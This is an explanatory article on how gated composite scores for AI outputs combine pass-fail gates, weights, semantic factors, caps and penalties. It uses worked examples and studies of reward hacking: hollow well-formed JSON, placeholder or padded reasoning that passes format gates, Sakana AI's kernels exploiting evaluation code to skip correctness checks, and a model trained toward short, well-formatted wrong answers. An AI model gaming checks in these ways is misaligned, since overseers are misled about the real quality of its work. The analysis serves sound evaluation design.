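# Gated composite scores: how pass-fail checks, weighted components, semantic factors, caps and penalties combine, and how they are gamed

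## What a gated composite score is

A gated composite score is a single number that an evaluator computes from several measurements of the same output and at least one pass-fail check, called a gate, that can set the number to zero. Evaluators of AI systems use such scores where an output can be good in some respects and bad in others. For example, a file written by a language model may open without error and include most of the expected content but still contain factual errors. The rest of the score is usually a weighted average of partial scores, often reduced by a further factor or limit.

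Chen, Aida and colleagues (2026) describe a typical gated composite score in *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader*. They trained a model to turn page images of Japanese documents into JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. An output scores zero if it does not parse as JSON, lacks the required list of page elements, breaks off before the end or degenerates badly. Otherwise, its score is the weighted sum of six partial scores: 0.45 for text similarity, 0.20 for tables, 0.15 for well-formed elements, 0.10 for the elements' position on the page, and 0.05 each for formulas and for the presence of picture descriptions.

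### Why evaluators want one number

When an evaluator compares two systems on six measures, each system will often win on some of them. A single combined score ranks them. Country rankings use composite scores for the same purpose, and the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes the benefits and risks. A composite score summarises a complex issue for decision-makers, and the public can read it more easily than many separate indicators. It can also hide a serious failing in one dimension, and its weights are open to dispute. Some critics cited in the handbook find the weighting so arbitrary that they would publish only the separate indicators.

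Both the convenience and the risk are visible in AI leaderboards. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 language models on extracting data into JSON and measured each in seven ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leads their overall table with 0.870, ahead of GLM-4.7 with 0.861. On the metric that they themselves call primary, the share of values that are exactly right, GLM-4.7 is ahead, by 0.804 to 0.798. The overall figures of these two models equal the plain mean of their seven metrics, and four of the seven concern structure, where GPT-5.4 is stronger. (Singh and colleagues give addresses at interfaze.ai and also rank an Interfaze model, in sixth place.)

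An evaluator can report the measurements separately instead of combining them. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) does this for the structural and semantic correctness of JSON output. Its semantic result still includes a small composite, because the score for function calls gives half the credit for choosing the right function and half for supplying the required parameters.

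### Training on a score

Ranking can live with two numbers. The other use of a composite score, as a reward in training, normally needs one.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. In the variant relevant here, the model produces several outputs for one prompt, a program scores each of them, and the training algorithm makes outputs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Chen and colleagues drew eight outputs for each of 32 prompts at a time. The algorithm learns only from differences within each group of eight, so it learns almost nothing from a prompt whose outputs all get the same reward. Chen and colleagues dropped such prompts before training began. The need for differences is a good reason to give partial scores. A reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else scores all wrong outputs the same. The composite reward in *Reinforcement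 Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) also gives credit for the right building blocks and the right structure, so a nearly correct output scores higher than one that is far off.

Reward hacking means raising the measured score while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. According to *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), it can appear in language models as verbosity, sycophancy (telling users what they like to hear) or gaming in code, and models in training also exploit composite scores. The training score alone can't reveal reward hacking, because that score just goes up. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore compares the training reward, which comes from one automatic grader, with a reference reward based on the unanimous verdict of three stronger models. Both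 rewards use the same criteria and weights, so a gap between them suggests a problem with the grader. The comparison can't reveal a fault in the criteria or weights, because both rewards would share it.

### The general form

One formula covers most of the scores in use:

S = G × min(C, m × P × B), where B = Σ wᵢsᵢ

The calculation starts with B, the weighted average of the components. Each component sᵢ is a partial score between 0 and 1, and the weights wᵢ add to 1, so B also lies between 0 and 1. The semantic factor m, between 0 and 1, scales B by how correct the output's meaning is. The penalty P also multiplies the score, and equals 1 for an output without violations. If each violation of some kind multiplies the score by p, then n of them multiply it by pⁿ, so two violations at p = 0.8 leave 0.64 of the score. Driving benchmarks penalise infractions in this way, so stopping the car early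 can sometimes give a higher score than driving on. The cap C limits the score, so an output with a grave fault cannot score above, say, 0.6 however good the rest is. The gate G is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Any part that a score does not use is set to 1 and has no effect.

The order in which the penalty and cap are applied can change the score. Suppose m × B is 0.9, the penalty multiplier is 0.5 and the cap is 0.6. The formula above applies the penalty first, which gives 0.45. That is already below the cap, so the cap has no effect. Applying the cap first and then the penalty gives 0.30.

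Real scores use some of these parts and combine them in different ways. The reward of Chen and colleagues is G × B. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) uses the minimum of three checks, on format, length and diversity, with no weighted sum. Each check is 0 or 1, so a response must pass all three to earn any reward.

In other rewards, the gate applies to only part of the sum. In *StructReward* (2026), on reasoning about images and text, a correct final answer earns 0.10 for correct formatting and 0.25 for the answer itself, and the model earns the reward for its reasoning steps only if the answer is correct. A wrong answer in perfect format therefore earns 0.10, however plausible the reasoning. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for reading text from page images, with 34 components in 16 panels. Its length gate multiplies only the seven content scores.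 This gate is a sliding factor that never falls below 0.3 for outputs that are too short, whereas G is always 1 or 0. Short outputs get no separate penalty because, according to the report, a penalty could let an empty output earn more than one with half of the page.

Composite scores also differ in where they include a grade for meaning. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) adds up nine components. Eight check form, and the ninth is a content grade from an LLM judge, a language model asked to grade another system's output. An output with the right form and worthless content therefore loses only the judge's share of the total.

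### Compensatory and non-compensatory scoring

These designs differ in how far strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. Suppose an output scores 0.9 for structure and 0.3 for meaning, with equal weights. The last two columns show the result if one of the two scores improves by 0.1.

| Rule | Score for 0.9 and 0.3 | Structure rises to 1.0 | Meaning rises to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
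| Weighted mean: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Weighted geometric mean: 0.9^0.5 × 0.3^0.5 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Hard gate: zero if meaning is below 0.5, otherwise the weighted mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the weighted mean, either improvement raises the score equally, so an optimiser (whatever is searching for a high score) will make the easier one. The geometric mean rises more when the weaker component improves, and the minimum rises only then. Under the hard gate, no improvement raises the score until the meaning component reaches 0.5, at which point the score jumps to 0.70.

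A score is compensatory if a large enough advantage in one component can offset a disadvantage in another, and non-compensatory if no advantage can. The OECD handbook illustrates the difference with two imaginary countries, one with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other with 6 on all four. Both have a plain mean of 6, although life in the two countries would be very different. The geometric mean is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. It also gives the first country more reason to improve its weak indicators, since one more point on any of them raises its score by 19 per cent, while a point on any indicator raises the second country's score by only 4 per cent. The handbook calls the geometric mean an in-between solution because it still lets strong indicators offset weak ones, but a country that is far behind on one indicator needs larger gains on the others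 to make up for it.

Examination boards face the same choice. A compensatory exam combines the marks from all parts into one total that decides whether a candidate passes, while a conjunctive exam requires a pass in every part. Onishi et al. (2018), writing about the Japanese board examination for family physicians, list patient safety and the need for proficiency in distinct skills among the reasons for the stricter conjunctive rule.

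The stricter rule can make the overall verdict less reliable, because a single unreliable part can ruin it. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, analysed a three-part exam that 147 medical students took in Heidelberg. Each part had a reliability above 0.75, but they estimated from a model that the overall verdict would agree with that of an equivalent second exam only at κ = 0.47, where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The figure was low partly because only seven of the 147 students failed at least one part, and κ tends to be low when one outcome is so rare.

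Onishi and his co-authors report a larger gap in a four-part exam taken by 251 candidates. Reliability is 0.86 when the parts compensate for each other and 0.33 when candidates must pass all four. The first figure describes how precisely the exam measures a total score and the second is a κ for pass-fail verdicts, so the difference between them does not measure how much reliability is lost by requiring a pass in every part.

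How much of this applies to scoring AI output depends on what the gate checks. A JSON parser always returns the same result for the same file, but an LLM judge may not, and each additional gate that relies on one raises the chance of an undeserved zero.

Many exams mix the two rules. *Guidance for standard setting*, from the UK's Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, notes that examiners tend to favour partially compensatory standards, which require a candidate to score above the pass mark in total and also meet a further condition. The clinical skills test for medical licensing in the United States, as Onishi and his co-authors described it in 2018, had three parts that candidates had to pass separately. Within one of those parts, the marks for physical examination and diagnostic reasoning counted towards a common score.

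The general form is a similar mixture. Components inside B compensate for each other freely, but nothing compensates for a failed gate. B and m compensate for each other only in part because they are multiplied, so a better structure raises the score but never above m.

### The running example

Suppose a program reads a document, such as a supplier's invoice, and writes its contents as JSON. An evaluator measures three components. Coverage, with weight 0.5, is the share of expected fields that are present. Types, with weight 0.2, is the share of values that have the right data type, such as a number where a number belongs. Links, with weight 0.3, is the share of cross-references that lead to an existing record, such as from an order line to a product. B is the weighted sum of these components. The semantic factor m measures how closely the values match the document's meaning, and G is 1 if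 a JSON parser accepts the output and 0 otherwise. No penalty or cap applies yet, so the score is S = G × m × B.

| Output | Coverage | Types | Links | B | m | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nearly complete and mostly accurate | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.801 |
| B, well formed but hollow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C, the same as A but without one bracket | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
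| D, incomplete but correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |

For output A the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.89, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.801.

Output B has every field, each with the right type, but most of the values are wrong. Models do produce such files. When Singh and colleagues had models extract data from meeting transcripts, 99.1 per cent of Qwen3-30B's outputs were valid JSON that fitted the required schema, but only 19.7 per cent of the values were exactly right. Exact matching gives no credit for "United States" where the reference has "American", or for correct items in a different order, but even on their softer measure, which credits overlapping words, the model scored only 0.394.

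The table gives the values C would have after a repair, because the evaluator's program cannot read the file as it stands and has nothing to measure. Software that expects JSON could not use the file either, though a zero looks severe for a missing bracket. A more generous rule can produce badly misleading scores, as *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) found in a benchmark of financial tasks. On one task, a DeepSeek model gave 200 responses that named no choice, which would score 0 if counted as failures. The benchmark's own code filled in "good", the most common correct answer, for 199 of them and matched the other through a table of synonyms, which produced a score of 0.66. Hermes-3, a model that did answer, scored only 0.345 against that same floor of 0.66.

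If these four outputs were the whole group for one prompt in training, their average score would be 0.418. A is 0.38 above the average and D is 0.15 above, so the algorithm makes outputs like these more likely. B is 0.12 below and C is 0.42 below, so the largest adjustment is against C, a file one bracket away from the best of the four. Without the semantic factor, B would score 1.00, more than any of the others, and training would favour hollow output.

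## The pass-fail gate

One missing bracket reduced output C's score from 0.801 to 0. Whether that is fair depends on which checks the gate contains, how their results combine, and how much of the score a failure removes. Most designers multiply the results. Each check returns 1 or 0, and G is the product, so a single failure makes G zero.

### From checks to a zero

The Structured Output Benchmark of Singh and colleagues has a gate of three checks. The response must parse as JSON, have an object or a list at its top level (a lone number or string fails), and fit the schema, the formal description of the fields and data types the task requires. The product of the three verdicts is the "hardening factor" h, which is multiplied into four of the seven metrics: exact values, overlapping words, the share of expected fields present, and the overall match of structure. A response that fails any check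 gets zero on all four.

The two metrics that concern values also have a second gate, for coverage. It uses F1, a kind of average (the harmonic mean) of the share of the output's fields that belong there and the share of expected fields that the output contains. On text, the gate is 1 if F1 is at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise. The schema check can't replace this gate, because a schema often doesn't specify how many items a list should have. In one record, the question is whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality. The expected answer contains six values: a name and a nationality for each man, a yes-or-no verdict and a line of reasoning. A response that lists only Ashby still fits the schema, but it has four of the six values and nothing superfluous, so its F1 is 0.8 and it fails the coverage gate. Its value accuracy is then 0 even if all four values are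 exactly right, whereas the plain metric would give 0.67. When ten or fewer values are expected, a response that leaves out even one fails. Singh and colleagues chose the thresholds without testing how much the results depend on them.

A check inside the gate can make a component redundant. Singh and colleagues also score the share of values with the right data type, but the schema check already covers types. In their overall table, the type score equals the pass rate to three decimals for all 21 models, so the mean of the seven metrics in effect counts the pass rate twice. The same would happen in the running example if G checked the schema as well as the syntax. Every passing output would have a types component of 1, and its weight of 0.2 would become a flat bonus for passing.

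Other gates check whether a result is safe or usable. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 industry experts to build *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional computer work. Its most common scoring pattern is "gate-and-score". In a machining task, for example, an AI agent writes the path that a cutting tool will follow through a block of material. If the path is free of collisions, the evaluation program measures how far the finished surface deviates from the intended shape. A collision sets the task score to 0, however accurate the rest of the part would be. Checking for collisions first makes sense because running a path with a collision on a real machine would risk damage. During quality control, experts check that the limits are neither impossibly narrow nor too generous.

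### Gates inside a tree

Failure in one part of a long task need not make the other parts worthless, so *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places gates at several levels. Its benchmark has 420 tasks for AI agents that operate a web browser, each with a tree of criteria. The leaves are single checks that score 1 or 0, each branch combines the scores below it, and the root gives the score for the task. Every node is either critical, meaning that its failure invalidates the result above it, or non-critical.

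The score s(v) of a branch v follows a rule that they call gate-then-average:

- s(v) = 0 if any critical child scores below 1;
- s(v) = the mean score of the non-critical children if all critical children score 1;
- s(v) = 1 if all critical children score 1 and there are no others.

Critical children therefore earn nothing towards the average. They only decide whether the average counts.

Suppose an agent has to recommend a laptop. The root has one critical leaf, "the laptop is within the budget", and two non-critical branches, for stock and reviews. The stock branch has a critical leaf, "the cited shop page shows this laptop", and two non-critical leaves about availability in two shops. The agent passes both critical leaves. It gets one of the two availability leaves right, so the stock branch scores 0.5. The reviews branch has three non-critical leaves, of which two pass, so it scores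 0.67. The root's score is the mean of the two branch scores, 0.58.

| Case | Stock | Reviews | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| The cited page shows a different laptop | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| The laptop is over budget | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| As described, but the stock branch is critical | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |

With a wrong page, the agent loses credit for the stock branch but keeps credit for the reviews, which is the advantage of a tree over one gate for the whole task. In the last row, a critical branch has earned half its credit, but a critical child must score exactly 1, so the branch counts as a failure and the zero passes up the tree. Relabelling one node changes the score from 0.58 to 0 for the same work. In CAP, a language model assigns these labels when it writes the scoring script, so some of the decisions that most affect the score rest on its judgement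 of which steps depend on others.

### The cost of strictness

Every check occasionally fails a good output. If a gate requires an output to pass k independent checks, and each check wrongly fails a share e of good outputs, the gate rejects 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ of them. At an error rate of 5 per cent, five checks reject about 23 per cent of good outputs (1 − 0.95⁵) and ten reject about 40 per cent. If the errors were not independent, the figure for five checks could range from 5 per cent, when all five fail the same good outputs, to 25 per cent, when no two fail the same one.

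Passing any output that at least four of the five checks accept would cut the loss from 23 to about 2 per cent. This rule suits checks that give five noisy opinions on the same question, but if they test different requirements, an output could fail the most important one and still pass.

Strictness also affects how good a system looks, even when the checks are right. Xu and colleagues report each system's mean root score and its success rate, which counts only tasks in which every node scores 1. Comet, Perplexity's commercial browser agent, had by far the highest mean score of any agent, 48 per cent, but a success rate of only 6 per cent. Manus had the highest success rate of any agent, 8 per cent, with a mean score of 23 per cent. Twelve computer science students, given an hour for each task, had a mean score of 35 per cent and a success rate of 10 per cent.

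Xu and colleagues attribute the students' low success rate to single omissions in long tasks, and they regard the mean score as more informative. Their other numbers only partly fit this explanation. The students passed about 35 per cent of the individual checks on actions and on reading visual content, so they failed far more than one check per task. A single slip could account for this only if it made many later checks fail too. The failures do seem to be clustered. A task has about eleven such checks on average, and if each had an independent 35 per cent chance of passing, almost no task would succeed completely.

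A gated average also mixes how often a system passes with how good its work is when it does. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, ranks last of 21 models on Singh and colleagues' text records, with a value accuracy of 0.693. Its pass rate is 0.858, mainly because 13.2 per cent of its responses did not parse. Since failed responses count as 0, dividing 0.693 by 0.858 gives the accuracy of the responses that passed, about 0.81, which would put the model thirteenth and level with GPT-5. This figure overstates GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy if it tended to fail on the harder records, but its main weakness is one that a better output format could fix.

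The same division helps explain a change in score. Singh and colleagues also tested constrained decoding, which forces a model's output to fit the schema during generation, on 115 meeting transcripts. Gemini-2.5-Flash's pass rate rose from 0.860 to 0.956 and its value accuracy from 0.237 to 0.270. Among responses that passed, accuracy rose only from 0.276 to 0.282, so about four-fifths of the gain came from getting more responses through the gate. This helps anyone who has to process the files, but it is only weak evidence that the model reads transcripts any better.

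When a single output fails the gate, its score gives no information about the rest of its quality. Output C scores 0, as an empty file would, so a developer who sees only S can't tell whether to repair a bracket or start again. Publishing each check's result beside the score would solve that problem for a human reader, but normally not for a training algorithm. An evaluator could also repair the file and cap its score instead of giving it a zero.

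### When nothing passes

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, trained two models to reason and answer in Cantonese, and the arithmetic of their method shows what an impassable gate does to learning. Within each group of outputs for one prompt, the algorithm turns the reward rᵢ of an output into an advantage, which determines how strongly training favours that output:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

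If every output in the group fails the gate, every reward equals the mean, so an output that is one character away from passing has no advantage over gibberish.

This can happen often even when passing is possible. If each output has a 1 per cent chance of passing, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no pass. With groups of sixteen, the size Cheng and colleagues used in their first stage of reinforcement learning, the figure is still 85 per cent.

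Their full reward is

R = m_lang × g_fmt × (0.5 × r_t + 0.5 × r̄_a)

r_t is the score for the task itself, such as answering a sum correctly. r̄_a is the mean of three auxiliary scores, for response length, reasoning length and words that mark steps in the reasoning. The format gate g_fmt is 1 or 0, and the multiplier m_lang is between 0 and 1, depending on the language and script of the output. This follows the general formula G × m × B, except that m measures language here and meaning in the running example.

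Before the second stage, Cheng and colleagues had the larger model attempt 13,225 tasks, eight times each or four times for programming. It never solved 28.0 per cent of them and always solved 18.4 per cent. They dropped both kinds when they trained that model, which saved 46.4 per cent of the compute for generating outputs, and they write that this lost no training signal. That is true of r_t, which is the same for every output on each of these tasks. The full reward can still differ between two wrong answers, because one may be in better Cantonese or closer to the preferred length. Training on the unsolved tasks would have taught the model something about form and language, though not about correctness.

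A designer can also make sure that a model is able to pass the gate before introducing it. An earlier round of training had left the smaller model leaving its reasoning block empty in 64.5 per cent of outputs. Cheng and colleagues first trained it on pairs of better and worse outputs, which largely restored the reasoning. They then introduced a reward with a gate on that block, starting with school arithmetic so that the model could learn the format and language on easy material, before moving to programming, science and other tasks.

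### Graded gates

The other remedy is to lower the score gradually instead of failing the output outright. For images and audio, Singh and colleagues replace the hard coverage gate with min(1, (F1/0.90)²). They call 0.90 a floor, as they do the 0.95 for text, but outputs with an F1 below 0.90 keep part of their score.

| F1 of the fields | Hard gate (text) | Graded gate (images and audio) |
|---|---|---|
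| 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the graded gate, the response that listed only one of the two directors would keep 0.79 of its value accuracy and score 0.53. Adding any field that belongs in the output now raises the score, and because of the square, the gains grow as the output nears the threshold. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.11 to the multiplier, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.21. Small measurement errors also do less damage, since falling from 0.95 to 0.94 no longer removes the whole score. The drawback is that incomplete outputs earn credit, so an optimiser may converge on them if the missing fields are hard to get right.

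The language multiplier of Cheng and colleagues works similarly. If the prompt calls for Cantonese, an output mainly in Latin letters gets 0. An output in Chinese characters gets 1 if a classifier identifies it as Cantonese or mixed, 0.55 if it is neutral and 0.10 if it is in Written Chinese, which follows Mandarin. A second factor lowers the result if more than 5 per cent of the characters are simplified, a form Hong Kong does not normally use. This factor falls to 0 at 20 per cent.

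Cheng and colleagues considered making language a fourth auxiliary score. It would have carried an eighth of the reward, less than the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so the model could have given up Cantonese to get more answers right. Under the multiplier, a correct and well-formed answer with its reasoning in Written Chinese scores at most 0.10, while a wrong answer in good Cantonese can score 0.50. This strong preference for language over correctness is deliberate. Allowing up to 0.10 also helps in training, because in a group where no output is in Cantonese, the better ones still score higher than the rest. A hard gate would set them all to zero.

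After this training, both models reasoned in Cantonese, and the larger model's average score on a Hong Kong benchmark rose from 64.17 to 73.16. Cheng and colleagues had enough compute for only one complete run at each model size, and they did not train a version without the gate or the multiplier. The result therefore shows that the whole reward can work, but not how much each part contributed.

### Passing with nothing inside

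An output can satisfy the wording of a check but miss its purpose. A check that forbids something is especially easy to pass by doing nothing. In the machining task, a cutting tool that never touches the block has no collisions, so its path would pass the gate, and only the comparison with the intended shape could reveal the failure. Publishing the share of collision-free paths as a separate result would have rewarded paths that cut nothing. This is one reason to run a do-nothing baseline through any new score.

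A model can sometimes pass a check that requires something to be present by supplying a placeholder. The format gate of Cheng and colleagues requires exactly one non-empty block of reasoning at the start of the output. It also rejects the placeholders "blank", "empty", "none", "na", "null" and "no reasoning". They added this list because the smaller model had earlier produced empty blocks. A quarter of that model's training examples had no reasoning, to preserve its ability to answer directly, and the model learned to open the block and close it immediately. Without the list, it could have passed the non-empty check by writing "none".

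A list of forbidden strings stops only the strings on it. If the model writes a meaningless word that isn't on the list in the block, then a short summary and the correct answer, all in acceptable Cantonese, the gate is 1. The auxiliary scores are 0 for reasoning steps, 1 for the length of the response and 0.1 for reasoning of under 100 characters, which gives a mean of 0.37. The meaningless word therefore raises the reward from 0 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37, or 0.68.

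The auxiliary scores give the model a reason to write more, since proper reasoning would bring the reward to 1. But 100 characters of padding with three words from the list of step markers would also bring it to 1, because no term in the formula tests whether the reasoning leads to the answer. The published results don't suggest that the models resorted to padding. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues print, the reasoning deals with the task.

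### When the check itself is faulty

Unlike the gates discussed so far, some gates fail to carry out the check their designers intended, and the consequences are worst when a large reward lies behind the gate. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Its score followed the usual rule for this work, also used in the benchmark KernelBench, that a kernel's speed counts only if the kernel produces the same results as a reference program. Outside users soon found that some of the reported speed-ups were not real. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a way to exploit memory in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A kernel that skips the calculation can be very fast,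 so a search for speed will favour kernels that exploit such a gap once it finds one. Sakana AI tightened its evaluation code and later released a benchmark, robust-kbench, that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

Checks are often faulty while a benchmark is being built. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn published research papers into 210 code-improvement tasks. In the main set of 180, 79 per cent of tasks needed at least one repair before acceptance. A language model then classified the passages in which the building agent described its repairs. By its classification, 66 per cent of the passages involved a check that could not detect the failure it was meant to catch, 54 per cent a check that inspected the wrong copy of the code, and 37 per cent a way to gain score without doing the intended work. The categories overlap, and the percentages are of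 passages, not tasks, but they suggest that gates should be tested too. The simplest test is to give a gate outputs with known faults and see whether it rejects them.

Wang and colleagues use two gates on the finished tasks. Automated checks cover file structure, interfaces, correctness and resource limits. A language model then reads the submitted code and gives zero reward to any submission that breaks the rules of the task, however well it performs. This second gate can catch tricks that nobody thought to program a check for. It also brings back the problem of noisy verdicts, since an honest submission gets zero reward if the model wrongly flags it.

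A score of 0 for failing the gate deters rule-breaking only if it is the lowest possible score. Wang and colleagues use a performance scale where the unimproved starting code scores 0 and a target solution scores 1, so honest code that performs worse than the starting code scores below 0. If a training reward used this scale without a lower limit, a solver caught breaking the rules would score higher than one whose honest attempt made the code perform worse.

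Experts and AI judges also disagreed about how well these tasks resist shortcuts. On the 90 tasks that both groups rated, human specialists gave an average rating of 4.09 out of 5 and a panel of three AI judges gave 4.67, but only the specialists had summaries of earlier solvers' results. According to the records, a solver reached test material or another solver's graded results in 22 of 480 series of attempts, although the design was supposed to prevent this. Wang and colleagues kept these runs in their main results. Leaving them out changed no model's median score by more than 0.006, so the leak did not distort this comparison. Training on the same tasks, however, would have given a solver an incentive to use the leak more often.

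## Weighted components and what the weights do

Once an output passes the gate, its score depends on B, the weighted sum, in which strong components can make up for weak ones at rates set by the weights. *Weighting methods*, a set of JRC training slides by Kovacic, lists two meanings of a weight: the importance of a component relative to the others, and the trade-off between them. Designers tend to choose weights for importance, but an optimiser responds to the trade-off.

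### A weight is an exchange rate

In a weighted sum, one unit of component i is worth wᵢ/wⱼ units of component j. In the running example, coverage has a weight of 0.5 and types a weight of 0.2, so one unit of coverage is worth 2.5 units of types. If coverage falls by 0.1, the score falls by 0.05, and a rise of 0.25 in types restores it. This rate is the same whether half of the fields are missing or almost none, and it holds until types reaches its maximum of 1.

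A component's weight determines how much an improvement adds to the score, but not how much work it takes. Suppose an hour of a developer's work would raise coverage by 0.02 or types by 0.10. The hour adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the score if spent on coverage, and 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 if spent on types. A developer who wants a high score will therefore work on types first, although its weight is less than half as large. In general, such a developer will work on the component where weight times improvement per hour is highest, and the designer controls only the weight.

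This reasoning comes from the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks and whose wage is a fixed sum plus a weighted sum of measured results. They mainly studied the case in which the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so that higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. Their leading example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may produce more pieces of lower quality, or wear out the machine.

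In the economic model, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the competing tasks get harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for results. Training can't use that solution because it needs differences in reward. Whatever the trained model can most easily change to earn reward tends to change first, although the training algorithm doesn't decide where to put its effort as a teacher does.

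### Meaning as one more component

The running example multiplied B by the semantic factor m. Suppose instead that the meaning score is added to the sum with a weight of w, and the three structural components split the remaining 1 − w in the same proportions as before. The hollow output B has perfect structure and a meaning score of 0.3, so it gets (1 − w) × 1 + w × 0.3, or 1 − 0.7w. Output D, which is incomplete but correct, gets (1 − w) × 0.57 + w × 1, or 0.57 + 0.43w.

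| Weight of meaning (w) | A, nearly complete | B, hollow | D, incomplete but correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.891 | 0.930 | 0.613 |
| 0.2 | 0.892 | 0.860 | 0.656 |
| 0.4 | 0.894 | 0.720 | 0.742 |
| 0.6 | 0.896 | 0.580 | 0.828 |

The hollow output scores higher than D when w is below about 0.38, and higher than even A when w is below about 0.15. If all four components had equal weights, a common default, the hollow output would score 0.825 and D, which is correct, would score 0.725.

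The threshold of 0.38 is specific to this pair of outputs. D trails the hollow file by 0.43 on structure and leads it by 0.70 on meaning, so the two tie when w is 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.70), or 0.38. A correct output with a structural score of only 0.3 would need w above 0.5 to beat the same hollow file. Raising w further would weaken the incentive to get the structure right. At w = 0.6, coverage accounts for only 0.2 of the total.

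### Equal weights in training

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded how an optimiser handled such a trade-off. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 10,000 mathematics problems with three rewards between 0 and 1. The accuracy reward checked the final answer against a reference. The format reward was 1 if the response consisted of a reasoning block followed by an answer block, and 0 otherwise. The length reward was 1 up to 2,800 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and fell to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped. Each reward had a weight of 1, so a perfect response earned 3.

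Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy leaves the format and length rewards, which together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two points out of three.

Format and length were easier to learn than mathematics, which would explain why accuracy failed to rise but not why it fell. A simple calculation suggests a reason. A response that reaches 3,000 tokens is cut off, so it loses the points for format and length and normally the one for accuracy too. Suppose the model can either reason at length, which always gives the right answer but finishes in time only with probability p, or guess quickly, which always gives a wrong one. Reasoning scores 3p on average and guessing scores 2, so guessing is better unless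 p is above two-thirds. Running out of space was a real risk. On AIME, the hardest of the three test sets, the untrained model's average length score was only 0.258, so at least 74 per cent of its responses went past 2,800 tokens.

Yuan and colleagues explain that the wrong answers then made recovery harder. The algorithm compares responses in groups of eight, and once short wrong answers fill most groups, few groups contain a correct response that could stand out.

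They call the failure "aggregation-induced reward hacking" because each of the three rewards measures what it should, and the problem comes from adding them up. A correct answer in the wrong format can earn the same total as a wrong answer in the right format, and the algorithm uses only the total.

The final test results, averaged over three problem sets, show the same issue in a ranking. Yuan and colleagues tested equal weights, their own adaptive method, and two earlier adaptive rules from a method called DRBO.

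| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO, more weight for fast improvers | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| DRBO, more weight for low scorers | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| Adaptive method of Yuan and colleagues | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

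Training with equal weights scores almost nine points higher on the plain mean than the new adaptive method, but the resulting model solves far fewer problems. It also scores much higher than the untrained model, even though the untrained model solves more problems. Anyone who used the equal-weighted sum for both training and evaluation would have noticed nothing wrong.

The weights only partly explain the model's behavior. A correct, well-formatted and short response would have earned all three points, and one of the DRBO rules reached a plain mean of 80.74. Training on the equal-weighted sum therefore produced a lower score on that sum than was achievable, which supports the view that the model got stuck.

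Giving accuracy a larger fixed weight helped, but with weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, accuracy was 45.92, still ten points below the untrained model. In the calculation above, guessing now scores 1.5, so reasoning scores higher once p is above a half.

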